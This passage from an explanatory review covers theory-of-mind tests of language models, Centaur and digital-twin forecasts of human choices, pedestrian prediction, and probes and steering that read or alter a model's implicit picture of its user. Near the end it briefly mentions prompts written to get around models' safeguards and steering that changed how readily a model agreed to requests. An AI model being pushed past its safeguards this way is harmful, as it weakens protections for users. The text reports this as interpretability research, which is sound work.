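| Mental state or action | People, one scene | GPT-4o, one scene | People, changes | GPT-4o, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
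| Belief | 84 | 81 | 78 | 45 |
| Emotion | 90 | 92 | 79 | 46 |
| Intention | 79 | 88 | 74 | 52 |
| Action | 77 | 95 | 76 | 56 |

GPT-4o matched or beat people on questions about single scenes, except on beliefs, where it did slightly worse. It did much worse than people on questions about changes. It may have beaten people on actions partly because GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, wrote the dramas, and the correct answers came from that model's plans for them.

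*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) examines why language models have difficulty tracking changes in beliefs. Its benchmark, DToM-Track, uses conversations in which a character's beliefs change at a known point. For example, Alex assumes he can book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. On average, six models identified the new belief 63.9% of the time but the earlier belief only 27.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

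Llama 3.3 70B had the highest overall score, 63.3%, and scored 40.9% on questions about old beliefs. Two smaller Llama models scored 12% and 16% on these questions, well below chance, which suggests that they often gave the new belief instead.

This could be a failure of memory more than of understanding minds. A model that can't recall what Alex used to believe might also fail to recall what the restaurant's policy used to be. Nguyen and colleagues compare the pattern to the way recent information interferes with older memories in people. They didn't give the test to people, though, and all six models are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

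In a support chat, it may not matter much why an assistant forgets what a customer believed ten messages ago. The assistant still can't explain why the customer made the choice she now regrets.

### The same question in another language

A model with a general theory of mind should infer much the same things about a story's characters when the story is translated. *XToM* (Chan, Yim et al., 2025) tested this with more than 15,000 questions in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. The stories came from three older benchmarks and were corrected by human translators.

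In the conversation-based part, where characters have access to different information, models answered factual questions well in every language, but their answers about beliefs were less accurate and less consistent. DeepSeek R1 scored 84.3% in Chinese and 75.5% in English. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.8% in English and 42.1% in Japanese, and GPT-4o scored 11 points higher in Japanese than in Chinese.

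The good factual scores suggest that the models understood the text, so poor translation or weak language skills can't be the whole explanation. But questions about beliefs are usually harder, and a slight weakness in a language may show only on hard questions. A fairer control would be factual questions that models find as hard as the belief questions.

Of these five tests, only DynToM's main results compare models with people who answered the same questions. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the scores probably understate what the best models could do by December 2026. But newer models don't always score high. GPT-5.4 on its own averaged only 73% on the benchmarks used for AutoToM.

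### Knowing and using

A language model can identify what a character believes but fail to use it when predicting what the character will do. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three small models on stories with separate questions about what a character knows and what the character will do. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Each question had two options, so guessing would average 50%.

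This is like saying that the customer doesn't know about her refund and then predicting that she won't complain because the money has arrived. When Saxena and colleagues reminded the model of the character's mental state, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%. So part of the problem was that the model didn't use an inference it could make. The largest of the three models had 20 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the best current systems.

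Games test more directly whether models use a theory of mind, because nobody asks the player about beliefs. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and several models play two games against computer opponents. In one, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer adapts, so the employee does well by anticipating its reactions. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people and adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned.

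In the employee game, telling other models to predict the employer's choice before making their own increased their earnings a great deal:

| Model | Average points per round, normal prompt | Average points, told to predict first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |

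Two of the three models earned more without predicting the employer any better than chance, so a player can evidently do better in this game without reading its opponent. The higher earnings therefore may not be further evidence of unused ability. GPT-5's success is also weaker evidence than it seems of an ability to understand human minds, because every opponent was an algorithm.

Models also vary widely in tasks that require action. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports on tasks in which a system must plan and act to affect what someone believes. Its statistics for the false-belief tasks indicate that GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people 55% and Claude Opus 4.1 36%.

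### The argument that GPT-4o lacks a theory of mind

None of these scores would satisfy researchers who think a theory of mind has to be a theory. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue as follows:

1. To have a theory of mind is to have a single causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and to use it both to predict actions and to explain them.
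2. Such a model gives coherent predictions, applies in the same way to situations that differ only on the surface, and makes inferences from actions that are consistent with its predictions of actions.
3. GPT-4o's predictions are fairly coherent, but they don't carry over to an equivalent situation, and they don't match its inferences.
4. So GPT-4o has no theory of mind, and its social skill must come from something else.

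A model could satisfy the first two premises without thinking like a person. It could use a strange account of what people want, as long as it applied that account consistently.

The third premise rests on two imaginary worlds. In one, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o every combination of what Jason likes, what he believes the containers hold and what they really hold (3 × 9 × 9 = 243 cases), and asked which container he would open. A model of human reasoning that includes beliefs, desires and effort fitted its answers better than simpler models that leave some of these out, which is the evidence that GPT-4o's predictions are coherent.

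In the other world, he is at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and he can't ask anyone which. Waiting here takes the place of walking in the first world, and every case in one world has a counterpart in the other. If GPT-4o used one theory for both, its answers in the two worlds should match almost perfectly. But the correlations (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) were much lower for everything except beliefs.

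| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| What he would do | 0.48 |
| What he believed, from what he did | 0.78 |
| What he liked, from what he did | 0.18 |
| What he believed and liked together | 0.39 |

The last test checks whether GPT-4o's predictions of actions are consistent with its explanations of them within a single world. Suppose GPT-4o gives Jason a 90% probability of walking to the basket if he dislikes apples and 10% if he likes them, and treats both tastes as equally likely at first. After he walks to the basket, Bayes' rule gives a 90% probability that he dislikes apples. If GPT-4o's answer is 50% instead, it isn't using the same model to predict his action and to explain it.

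GPT-4o failed this test in both worlds. It also fell short on an easier version, which only required it to predict the action it had just seen from the beliefs and desires it had inferred.

The comparison between worlds is weaker evidence for the third premise than the test within a single world. Waiting 85 minutes may be much more of a burden than walking 50 steps, so someone with a perfectly consistent theory could predict that Jason would walk for his favourite fruit but not wait for his favourite film. In the model of human reasoning, Jason opens the nearby box in 85% of cases, so the correlation for actions depends heavily on the few cases where he doesn't. The test within a single world avoids the first of these problems.

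### Three replies

Muchovej and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November of that year, and reasoning models have since become better at handling altered stories. The researchers expect other language models to fail too, because models in general struggle to learn causal structure from statistical patterns, but they acknowledge that they tested only one model. None of the newer results described here repeats their test, so the conclusion is reasonably well supported for GPT-4o but remains open for its successors.

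People are inconsistent as well. Adults fail some altered tests, and the graduate students who took DynToM got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. Muchovej and colleagues chose not to use people as the standard, because they were asking whether GPT-4o has any theory of mind, human or otherwise. But they still had to decide how much consistency to require, and they required near perfection. If people's answers in the two worlds correlated at only 0.6, most readers would conclude that the standard is too strict, rather than that people lack a theory of mind.

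A system may also predict people well without a theory of mind, as the behaviour-reader did in Borg's example of Jill at the tap. Muchovej and colleagues accept that models can be socially skilled without one, but argue that having one would give us more reason to trust a model in situations far from its training data, where associations are most likely to fail.

Evidence from inside a model complicates this choice between theory and association. Sahin and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5 14B, a small language model, solves three kinds of problem. In the first, a character's belief goes out of date. In the second, a photograph goes out of date because someone moves the object after the picture is taken. In the third, a copied list in Python code keeps its old value after the original changes.

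Researchers swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, and measured how the model's answers changed. Largely the same heads detected a mismatch with the current facts in questions about beliefs, photographs and code. The researchers then calculated how the heads' activity differs between accurate and outdated photographs, and added that difference to the heads' activity while the model answered questions about beliefs. This shifted its answers at least as much as the corresponding difference for beliefs did. The difference for code had about three quarters of the effect.

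Memorising false-belief stories would not easily explain this result, because Python lists look nothing like those stories. The result also counts against a mechanism specialised for minds, at least for this task. People seem to have such a mechanism, since a region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has another mechanism that handles only beliefs. Keeping track of outdated information is also only one part of theory of mind, and it wouldn't by itself let a model predict what Jason will do if he hates apples.

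### What would change each side's mind

The disagreement is mostly about whether it matters how a system gets its answers. If only test performance matters, the evidence has moved in the models' favour since 2023. If the latest models failed simple new variations of the tests that nearly all adults pass, that would be a reason to reconsider.

Anyone who thinks a theory of mind requires a causal model should want Muchovej and colleagues' tests repeated on current models and on people, in several newly invented worlds where the costs are easier to compare. If people were highly consistent and the models were not, the sceptical conclusion would extend beyond GPT-4o. If a model were as consistent as people, it would be hard to argue on these grounds that people have a theory of mind and the model does not.

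The claim that a theory of mind makes a system more reliable needs a separate experiment. Researchers could take models with equal scores on familiar tests but different levels of consistency, and compare how well they predict real people in unfamiliar situations. If the more consistent models did better, even a company that only wants accurate predictions from a support chatbot would have reason to care about theory of mind. Otherwise, the company could ignore consistency, though it would still matter to psychologists and philosophers.

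## Predicting what people will do

A counsellor may correctly infer that a smoker wants to quit but not know whether she will smoke tonight, because that also depends on how strong her craving is and whether a friend offers her a cigarette. In Bayesian goal inference, inferring her state from her words requires P(state | words), while predicting what she will do in that state requires P(action | state).

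Even a system that knew a person's state of mind perfectly would make some wrong predictions. If 60% of people in exactly the same state smoke on a given evening, the best prediction for each of them is that they will smoke, and it will be wrong 40% of the time.

### Testing both abilities

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately, using real conversations from counselling, emotional support and appeals for charity donations.

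In the first task, a model reads about 200 words of conversation and chooses which of four descriptions fits a speaker's mental state. The questions cover beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust in the other speaker. In the second task, the model sees a description of all six states but none of the conversation, and chooses which of four continuations fits those states. Random guessing would score 25% on both. The table gives the range of scores across the three kinds of conversation.

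| | Inferring the state (%) | Choosing the continuation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99 | 80–87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97 | 20–38 |
| GPT-5 | 93–95 | 15–17 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99 | 10–12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27–35 | 7–17 |
| People without training | 24–32 | Not tested |

Of the 14 models, only Gemini 3 Pro did well on both tasks. On a sample of 20 questions from the second task, a professional counsellor answered all 20 correctly. Gemini 3 Pro got 16 right, as did one of the paper's co-authors, who has experience of assessing such dialogues.

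GPT-5 scored well below chance on the second task, so it must have favoured particular wrong answers. GPT-4o had written the wrong answers to resemble the right one. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 scored between 62% and 95%. It could apparently match a mental state to the right topic, but not to the right response within that topic.

Restoring the full conversation raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 28% to 65% on a sample of 100 questions. GPT-5 still scored only 23%, so missing context doesn't explain its low score. There may have been a technical problem, because 5 of the 50 GPT-5 reasoning records the researchers examined were about something unrelated.

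The comparison with people is much weaker than the comparison between tasks. Untrained people did no better than chance at inferring mental states in two of the three kinds of conversation, and they tended to pick the same wrong answers as one another. The questions may be hard, or the reference answers, which GPT-4o drafted, may suit language models better than people. In the second task, only about half of the questions had enough agreement among professional checkers to be kept, and the experts saw just 20 of those.

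### Models trained on human choices

A forecaster can also rely on behaviour-reading and learn directly from records of what people did. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In one experiment, people repeatedly choose between two slot machines and see how many points they win. Centaur reads the instructions and everything that has happened so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

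Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, as well as on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person made. These figures are geometric means calculated from the paper's average losses, and a few confident mistakes can lower them sharply.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
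|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Some of these tests were much easier than others. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the structure of the task the same. Psych-101 had no experiments with three slot machines, but it had some with two and some with more than three. Logical reasoning was further from the training data, and Centaur had a real but small advantage there.

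### Centaur's critics

Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the same button five times will probably press it again, whatever the task. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur beat the specialised models even when it received no description of the task.

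*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J, but kept the record of what each person had seen and done. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did. When given only the sequence of button presses, it beat them on two of the four tasks. It did best with the original text, so it had used some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

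Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The test with the false instruction is weak evidence for this, because the record showed people choosing other letters. A good forecaster would notice that people weren't following the instruction and ignore it too.

A more serious problem arises when Centaur has to generate a whole sequence of choices instead of predicting a person's next one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two slot machines. Machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 pays out 20%, until the odds swap after 50 turns. People mostly stay with one machine and switch after the swap, so a model that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right on most turns. But if the model plays the game itself, the last choice is its own, so it may never switch.

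Centaur had some of this weakness. It predicted the next choice in this game better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. The comparison data came from a standard model of learning, not people. In another slot-machine game, Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike real players, Centaur didn't explore more when it had more turns left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in that game, so the two groups disagree about how closely its play resembles people's.

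Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, also found behaviour that no person could produce. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a *Science* news report. Bowers also objects that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. That objection matters to a psychologist who wants a theory of memory, but much less to a company that wants a forecast. The recall result should worry both, because it shows that Centaur can fail badly in a simple situation outside its training data.

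### Replies from Centaur's creators

Centaur's creators did not answer questions from Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) about Liu and Ding's study, but some of their later work is relevant to the criticisms. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201, a larger collection. Centaur's extra training still improved its predictions, by a modest 0.28 standard deviations on average. This is evidence that Centaur did more than memorise its training tasks, but it doesn't show that Centaur behaves like a person when it acts alone.

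The same paper found that training a language model to be an assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people. The gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. A likely reason is that developers train assistants to give correct answers, while people often make mistakes. Someone forecasting human choices may therefore do better with the raw model than with the chatbot built from it.

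Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, accept that predicting choices well is not enough. Their new model, CORE, has a layered memory that stores the difference between predicted and actual outcomes and gradually fades. It has roughly 100,000 times fewer parameters than Centaur but predicted choices better in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison may favour CORE because it had trained on other sessions of the same experiments, some of which were probably new to Centaur.

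Binz and Schulz also let CORE act alone and checked whether it reproduced 67 published findings. It reproduced 50, including all 11 about exploration but only 7 of 12 about language and social judgement. CORE was trained only on psychology experiments, so it lacks the everyday knowledge that people bring to social questions. Predicting whether a customer will cancel her contract would require much of that knowledge.

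### The average, the spread and the individual

"Predicting people" can mean at least three things. A phone company might want to know its customers' average satisfaction, to see whether a new policy is working. It might want to know how much satisfaction varies between customers, because a few furious customers can cause more trouble than many mildly annoyed ones. Or it might want to know whether a particular customer will cancel tomorrow.

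A model can predict people's average response perfectly and still be useless for predicting how much their responses vary or how any one person will respond. Suppose half the customers rate a service 1 out of 7 and half rate it 7. A model that predicts 4 for everyone gets the average exactly right, but it predicts no variation and is wrong by three points about every customer.

A model can get both the average and the spread right and still predict individual customers badly. If another model assigns 1s and 7s at random, in equal numbers, it will match both figures but be off by six points for about half the customers, so its average error is again three points.

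A model can correctly predict how many people will do something without identifying who will do it. If 30% of customers cancel, a model that gives each of them a 30% chance of cancelling is right about the group, but the company can't use it to decide which customers to call.

### Simulating particular people

Some researchers try to predict individuals by giving a language model a lot of information about one person and asking it to answer as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins scored 0.83 on a large social survey, or 0.86 when they were also given survey answers. Each score is the twins' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers. For example, if people repeat their answers 80% of the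 time and a twin matches them 68% of the time, the twin scores 0.85.

Twins that had only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74, so the interviews added less than the headline figure suggests. The twins scored lower, at 0.66, in economic games, where people had to make decisions rather than describe their opinions.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started with digital twins of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. They then invited those people back for 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with their twin's on 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share an article or apply for a job.

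The twins' estimates of group averages were off by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly as accurate as asking ten people. Their answers varied too little on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The next table shows how well they predicted individuals. An accuracy of 1 means no error, and an error of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 gives 0.83. The correlation shows how well the model tells people apart.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
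|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.75 is only slightly higher than the 0.73 achieved by a model given no information about the person. Their correlation of 0.20 means that they account for only about 4% of the differences between people. The 500 answers improved the ranking of people but did not bring the predictions closer to what people said. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, while the full twins predict 3 and 5. The twins get the order right, but both models are off by one point for each person.

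The twins in this test mostly used GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, and none did better overall. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. Most models' predictions stayed close to those they would have made for anyone, with GPT-4 as a partial exception.

A person's recent behaviour in the same situation may be more useful than a long profile. In the study of Psych-201, adding details such as age, education and questionnaire scores barely changed the predictions of individual choices, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. But Centaur's predictions improved a lot when it was given a person's earlier choices in the task. Its critics call this a shortcut, which is a fair objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but earlier choices are often the best evidence available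 for predicting what a person will do next.

### Forecasting where a pedestrian will go

A self-driving car has to predict within seconds what people it has never encountered will do. It first detects each person and tracks their recent positions. A neural network then combines these with the road layout, the traffic lights and the movements of nearby vehicles, and produces several possible paths with a probability for each. In a public benchmark from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, models receive one second of past movement and predict up to six paths over the next eight seconds.

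For the man at the kerb in the earlier example of a driver, the system might give a 70% probability that he waits, 25% that he crosses and 5% that he walks along the pavement. If crossing would put him four metres into the road after three seconds, his average position would be one metre into the road, where he almost certainly won't be, so the system needs separate paths rather than a single best estimate.

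The car then chooses a speed based on what would happen on each path. Like a human driver, it should slow down even if he is unlikely to cross. But a car that slowed for every 0.1% risk would barely move through a busy town, so small probabilities have to be accurate too. Benchmarks can miss errors in these probabilities, because a common score counts only the predicted path closest to the one the person took. If he crosses, a model gets full credit for including that path, even if it gave the path a probability of 1% and people in that situation cross 25% of the time.

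The simplest way to predict people's movement is to assume that they will keep going at the same speed in the same direction. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would be 2.8 metres further on in two seconds. This method is hard to beat when people are walking steadily. In 2020, Schöller and colleagues found that it outperformed several neural networks on standard pedestrian data. It fails when movement is about to change, since it predicts that a man standing at the kerb will stay there even if he is about to cross.

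Estimating a pedestrian's intention can improve predictions of where they will walk. In 2019, Rasouli and colleagues asked people to watch video from a car and judge whether pedestrians wanted to cross, then trained a model on those judgements. The model forecast pedestrians' paths more accurately when it used its estimate of intention as well as their observed movement. However, it learned intention from observers' judgements, which may not match what the pedestrians had decided.

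Engineers may not need to represent intention explicitly. In 2025, Waymo researchers reported that forecasts of road users' movements improved steadily as they used more data and computing power. A large network could learn that people who look over their shoulder often step into the road, without anyone labelling what they intend. A system that predicts that a pedestrian intends to cross must also predict when, because he may wait for a car to pass.

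### When a forecast changes behaviour

The man's decision also depends on what the car does. He may take it slowing down as a sign that he can cross, but will probably wait if it keeps going. The car therefore needs two forecasts, such as an 80% chance that he crosses if it slows and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Over months, pedestrians may also learn that driverless cars nearly always stop, and step out more often than they did in the training data.

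Acting on a correct forecast can make it look wrong. Suppose a phone company predicts that 60% of a group of customers will cancel, so it offers them a discount and only 30% do. A model trained on the new records will predict that 30% of similar customers will cancel. If the company offers discounts only when the forecast is above 50%, it will stop offering them, and 60% will cancel.

Forecasts can also settle at a value that comes true only because the company acts on it. Let p be the forecast and f(p) the share of customers who cancel after the company has responded. The forecast is correct when p = f(p). If the company offers larger discounts when the forecast is higher, so that

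f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p,

then a forecast of 40% is exactly right, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. But without any discounts, 60% would cancel. A manager who saw only that the forecasts were accurate could badly underestimate how much the discounts were doing. Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem the name performative prediction in 2020.

Some forecasts help cause what they predict. If a school's software predicts that a pupil will fail algebra and the teacher gives her easier work, she may fail because she never learned the material, which would make the software look accurate.

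The phone company can measure the effect of its discounts by withholding them from a random 5% of customers, though it will lose some of them. Because a similar experiment with braking would endanger pedestrians, a car company has to rely more on simulation, which requires a good model of how pedestrians respond to cars.

People can also change their behaviour on purpose once they know a system is predicting them. Customers who discover the word "cancel" brings a discount will use it even when they plan to stay. Simulated people may be a poor guide to how common this is. In one of Peng and colleagues' studies, the digital twins were more likely than the real people to choose what they consumed online in order to influence later recommendations. A company that tested its system on the twins would overestimate how many of its users would game it.

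## How a language model represents the person it is talking to

A phone company can use years of records to predict whether a customer will cancel. A chatbot talking to her for the first time has only what she types, but its reply may still depend on what sort of person she seems to be. The information that the reply depends on can be in two different places.

An explicit user model is a stored profile or memory that someone could read, while an implicit user model is a pattern in a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Because an implicit model isn't written down, researchers have to find out which of these numbers, if any, carry information about the user.

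An explicit model may still be hidden from the user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes assistants that keep information about a person across conversations and assemble the relevant part for each request. When asked for dinner recipes, an assistant might use a stored note about the user's nut allergy and ignore one about her job. The user sees only the recipes, but after getting several without nuts, she might guess that the assistant has stored her allergy.

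### Why predicting text could produce a user model

Most of the text that language models learn to predict comes from people, and what people write next depends on who they are and how they feel. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* gives the example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one.

The advantage of tracking the writer is easy to see in a formula. If writers come in several types, then

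P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(next words | type, text so far) × P(type | text so far),

where the sum runs over the types. Suppose that after "this is the third time I have called", angry writers ask for a manager 40% of the time and calm writers 5%. If the earlier text makes anger 70% likely, the right forecast is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 29.5%. If it makes anger only 20% likely, the right forecast is 12%. A network that estimates the writer's anger can get both right.

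As with beliefs, a language model needs far fewer links if it estimates the person's anger once and predicts from that than if it links each phrase directly to each continuation, though it could learn to do either. This makes it plausible that networks have an implicit user model, but does not prove that any do.

*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 forum post, reported that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer facts about people from their essays alone. This shows that a model can make such inferences when asked. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out whether it also makes them while answering an ordinary question, such as one about flights.

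### How probes and steering work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property of the user from one of these lists. To build a probe for income, researchers

1. collect conversations with users whose income they know,
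2. run the conversations through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer and token,
3. train the probe to predict income from the activations, and
4. test it on conversations that it has not seen.

The probe usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for high-income users and (1, 1) for low-income users. A probe that computes 2 × the first number − 4 gets 2 for the high-income average and −2 for the low-income average. The standard logistic formula converts these totals into an 88% and a 12% probability of high income.

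A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes what the model writes. A common method, described in *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's and add the difference to the model's activations as it runs. In the example, the step from high to low income is (1, 1) − (3, 1) = (−2, 0). Adding this to the activations for a new user, (3, 2), gives (1, 2), and the probe's estimate drops from 88% to 12%.

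That drop is expected, because the researchers changed the number that the probe reads. They learn more by checking whether the model then recommends cheaper hotels.

### A dashboard for Llama 2

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used both methods to test whether Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, represents a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable collection of real conversations, so they generated 13,900 by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 role-play users with these attributes.

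The researchers added the words "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained "reading probes" on the last token. These probes were right for 94% to 98% of new conversations. The researchers also trained "control probes" on the end of the user's last message, which were slightly less accurate but better for steering the model.

To test steering, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style hair for a formal event. Llama 2 answered each question twice, with its activations pushed towards one group and then towards the opposite group, and GPT-4 judged which answer suited which group. With the control probes, GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some effects of steering were unwelcome. For example, Llama 2 normally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it claimed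 that there were no direct flights after a push towards low socioeconomic status.

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings next to the chat and let users change them. Nineteen people tried it. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his status to "low" and got an eight-day one. Several women got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Participants strongly wanted to see the readings, though five were uncomfortable that the system inferred their demographics.

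After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right 78% of the time about participants' age, gender and education. A program that always answered "adult woman with a degree" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 64, and 11 were women.

### The objection from wording

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) objects that the probes' high accuracy may reveal little about Llama 2. Garg trained a simple classifier on the same role-played conversations, using only short sequences of words and letters, without a language model. The table compares its accuracy with Chen and colleagues' results, in percent.

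| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 100 |
| Gender | 50 | 92 | 94 | 91 | 93 |
| Education | 33 | 97 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 97 |

The differences between the wording classifier and the reading probes are within the margin of error. The role-players had instructions to make each attribute show, so the wording nearly always revealed it. The classifier also picked up patterns typical of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

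Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the available improvement it achieves:

(probe's score − wording score) / (best possible score − wording score)

For gender, this is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, but the gap is too small for the figure to mean much. Other claims about language models pass the same check easily. Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones about the sizes of numbers scored 97% when tested on Spanish translations, while a wording classifier scored 49%.

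Chen and colleagues had pointed out that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, which they thought suggested that the probes were not just relying on the raw text. This is weak evidence against Garg's objection, because information from the rest of the conversation reaches the last token layer by layer. Accuracy could therefore rise with depth even if that information were only about which telltale words had appeared.

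Garg doesn't conclude that Llama 2 lacks a user model, only that these accuracies can't show whether it has one.

### What remains, and what would settle it

The objection is about reading the model's activations, so it doesn't affect the steering results. Those results show that something in Llama 2's activations affects its answers in ways that fit stereotypes of age, gender, education and class. Even when the dashboard was wrong about the person, it sometimes matched the model's behaviour. One man who had not mentioned his gender saw that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses.

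But steering doesn't establish that the direction represents the user. Pushing the model towards "female" might make words about dresses more likely, whoever is asking. A large enough push can also put the model into a state that it would never reach by itself.

Garg suggests testing probes on conversations whose wording doesn't directly reveal the attribute. The text must still contain some evidence, or the attribute couldn't be inferred at all. For age, researchers could train a probe on users who mention school or retirement, then test it on a user who remembers watching the first moon landing live. A classifier that uses only wording, and whose training data never mentioned the moon landing, should do no better than chance, while a language model that has learned the date of the landing could infer that the user is old.

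If the probe succeeded, the researchers could remove the direction it reads and ask the model for advice on a topic such as pensions. The advice should become less suited to an older person, while answers unrelated to the user's age should stay the same. Passing both parts of the test would be strong evidence of a user model. If the probe failed whenever the wording classifier did, the simpler explanation would be that the probe was only detecting wording.

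### User models in real conversations

Later work moves away from role-played demographics. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), a report from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues trained decoders to extract a model's assumptions about its user from its activations. The decoders did better than asking the model directly, and they predicted how its behaviour would change when the researchers edited its internal workings.

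In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts written to get around models' safeguards. After each conversation or prompt, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, from continent to emotional state, and treated its answers as its beliefs about that user, whether or not they were true. They then compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and fed these to a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression during training until the second copy gave the same answers as the first.

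In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the 128 numbers changed 78% of the model's answers about the user to the intended one, compared with 21% when the same method used the original activations and 13% for a random push of equal size. However, steering with the 128 numbers also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so it was far from precise. It also affected behaviour outside the quiz, such as which film a model recommended. Changing the user's apparent intentions altered how readily the model agreed to some requests.

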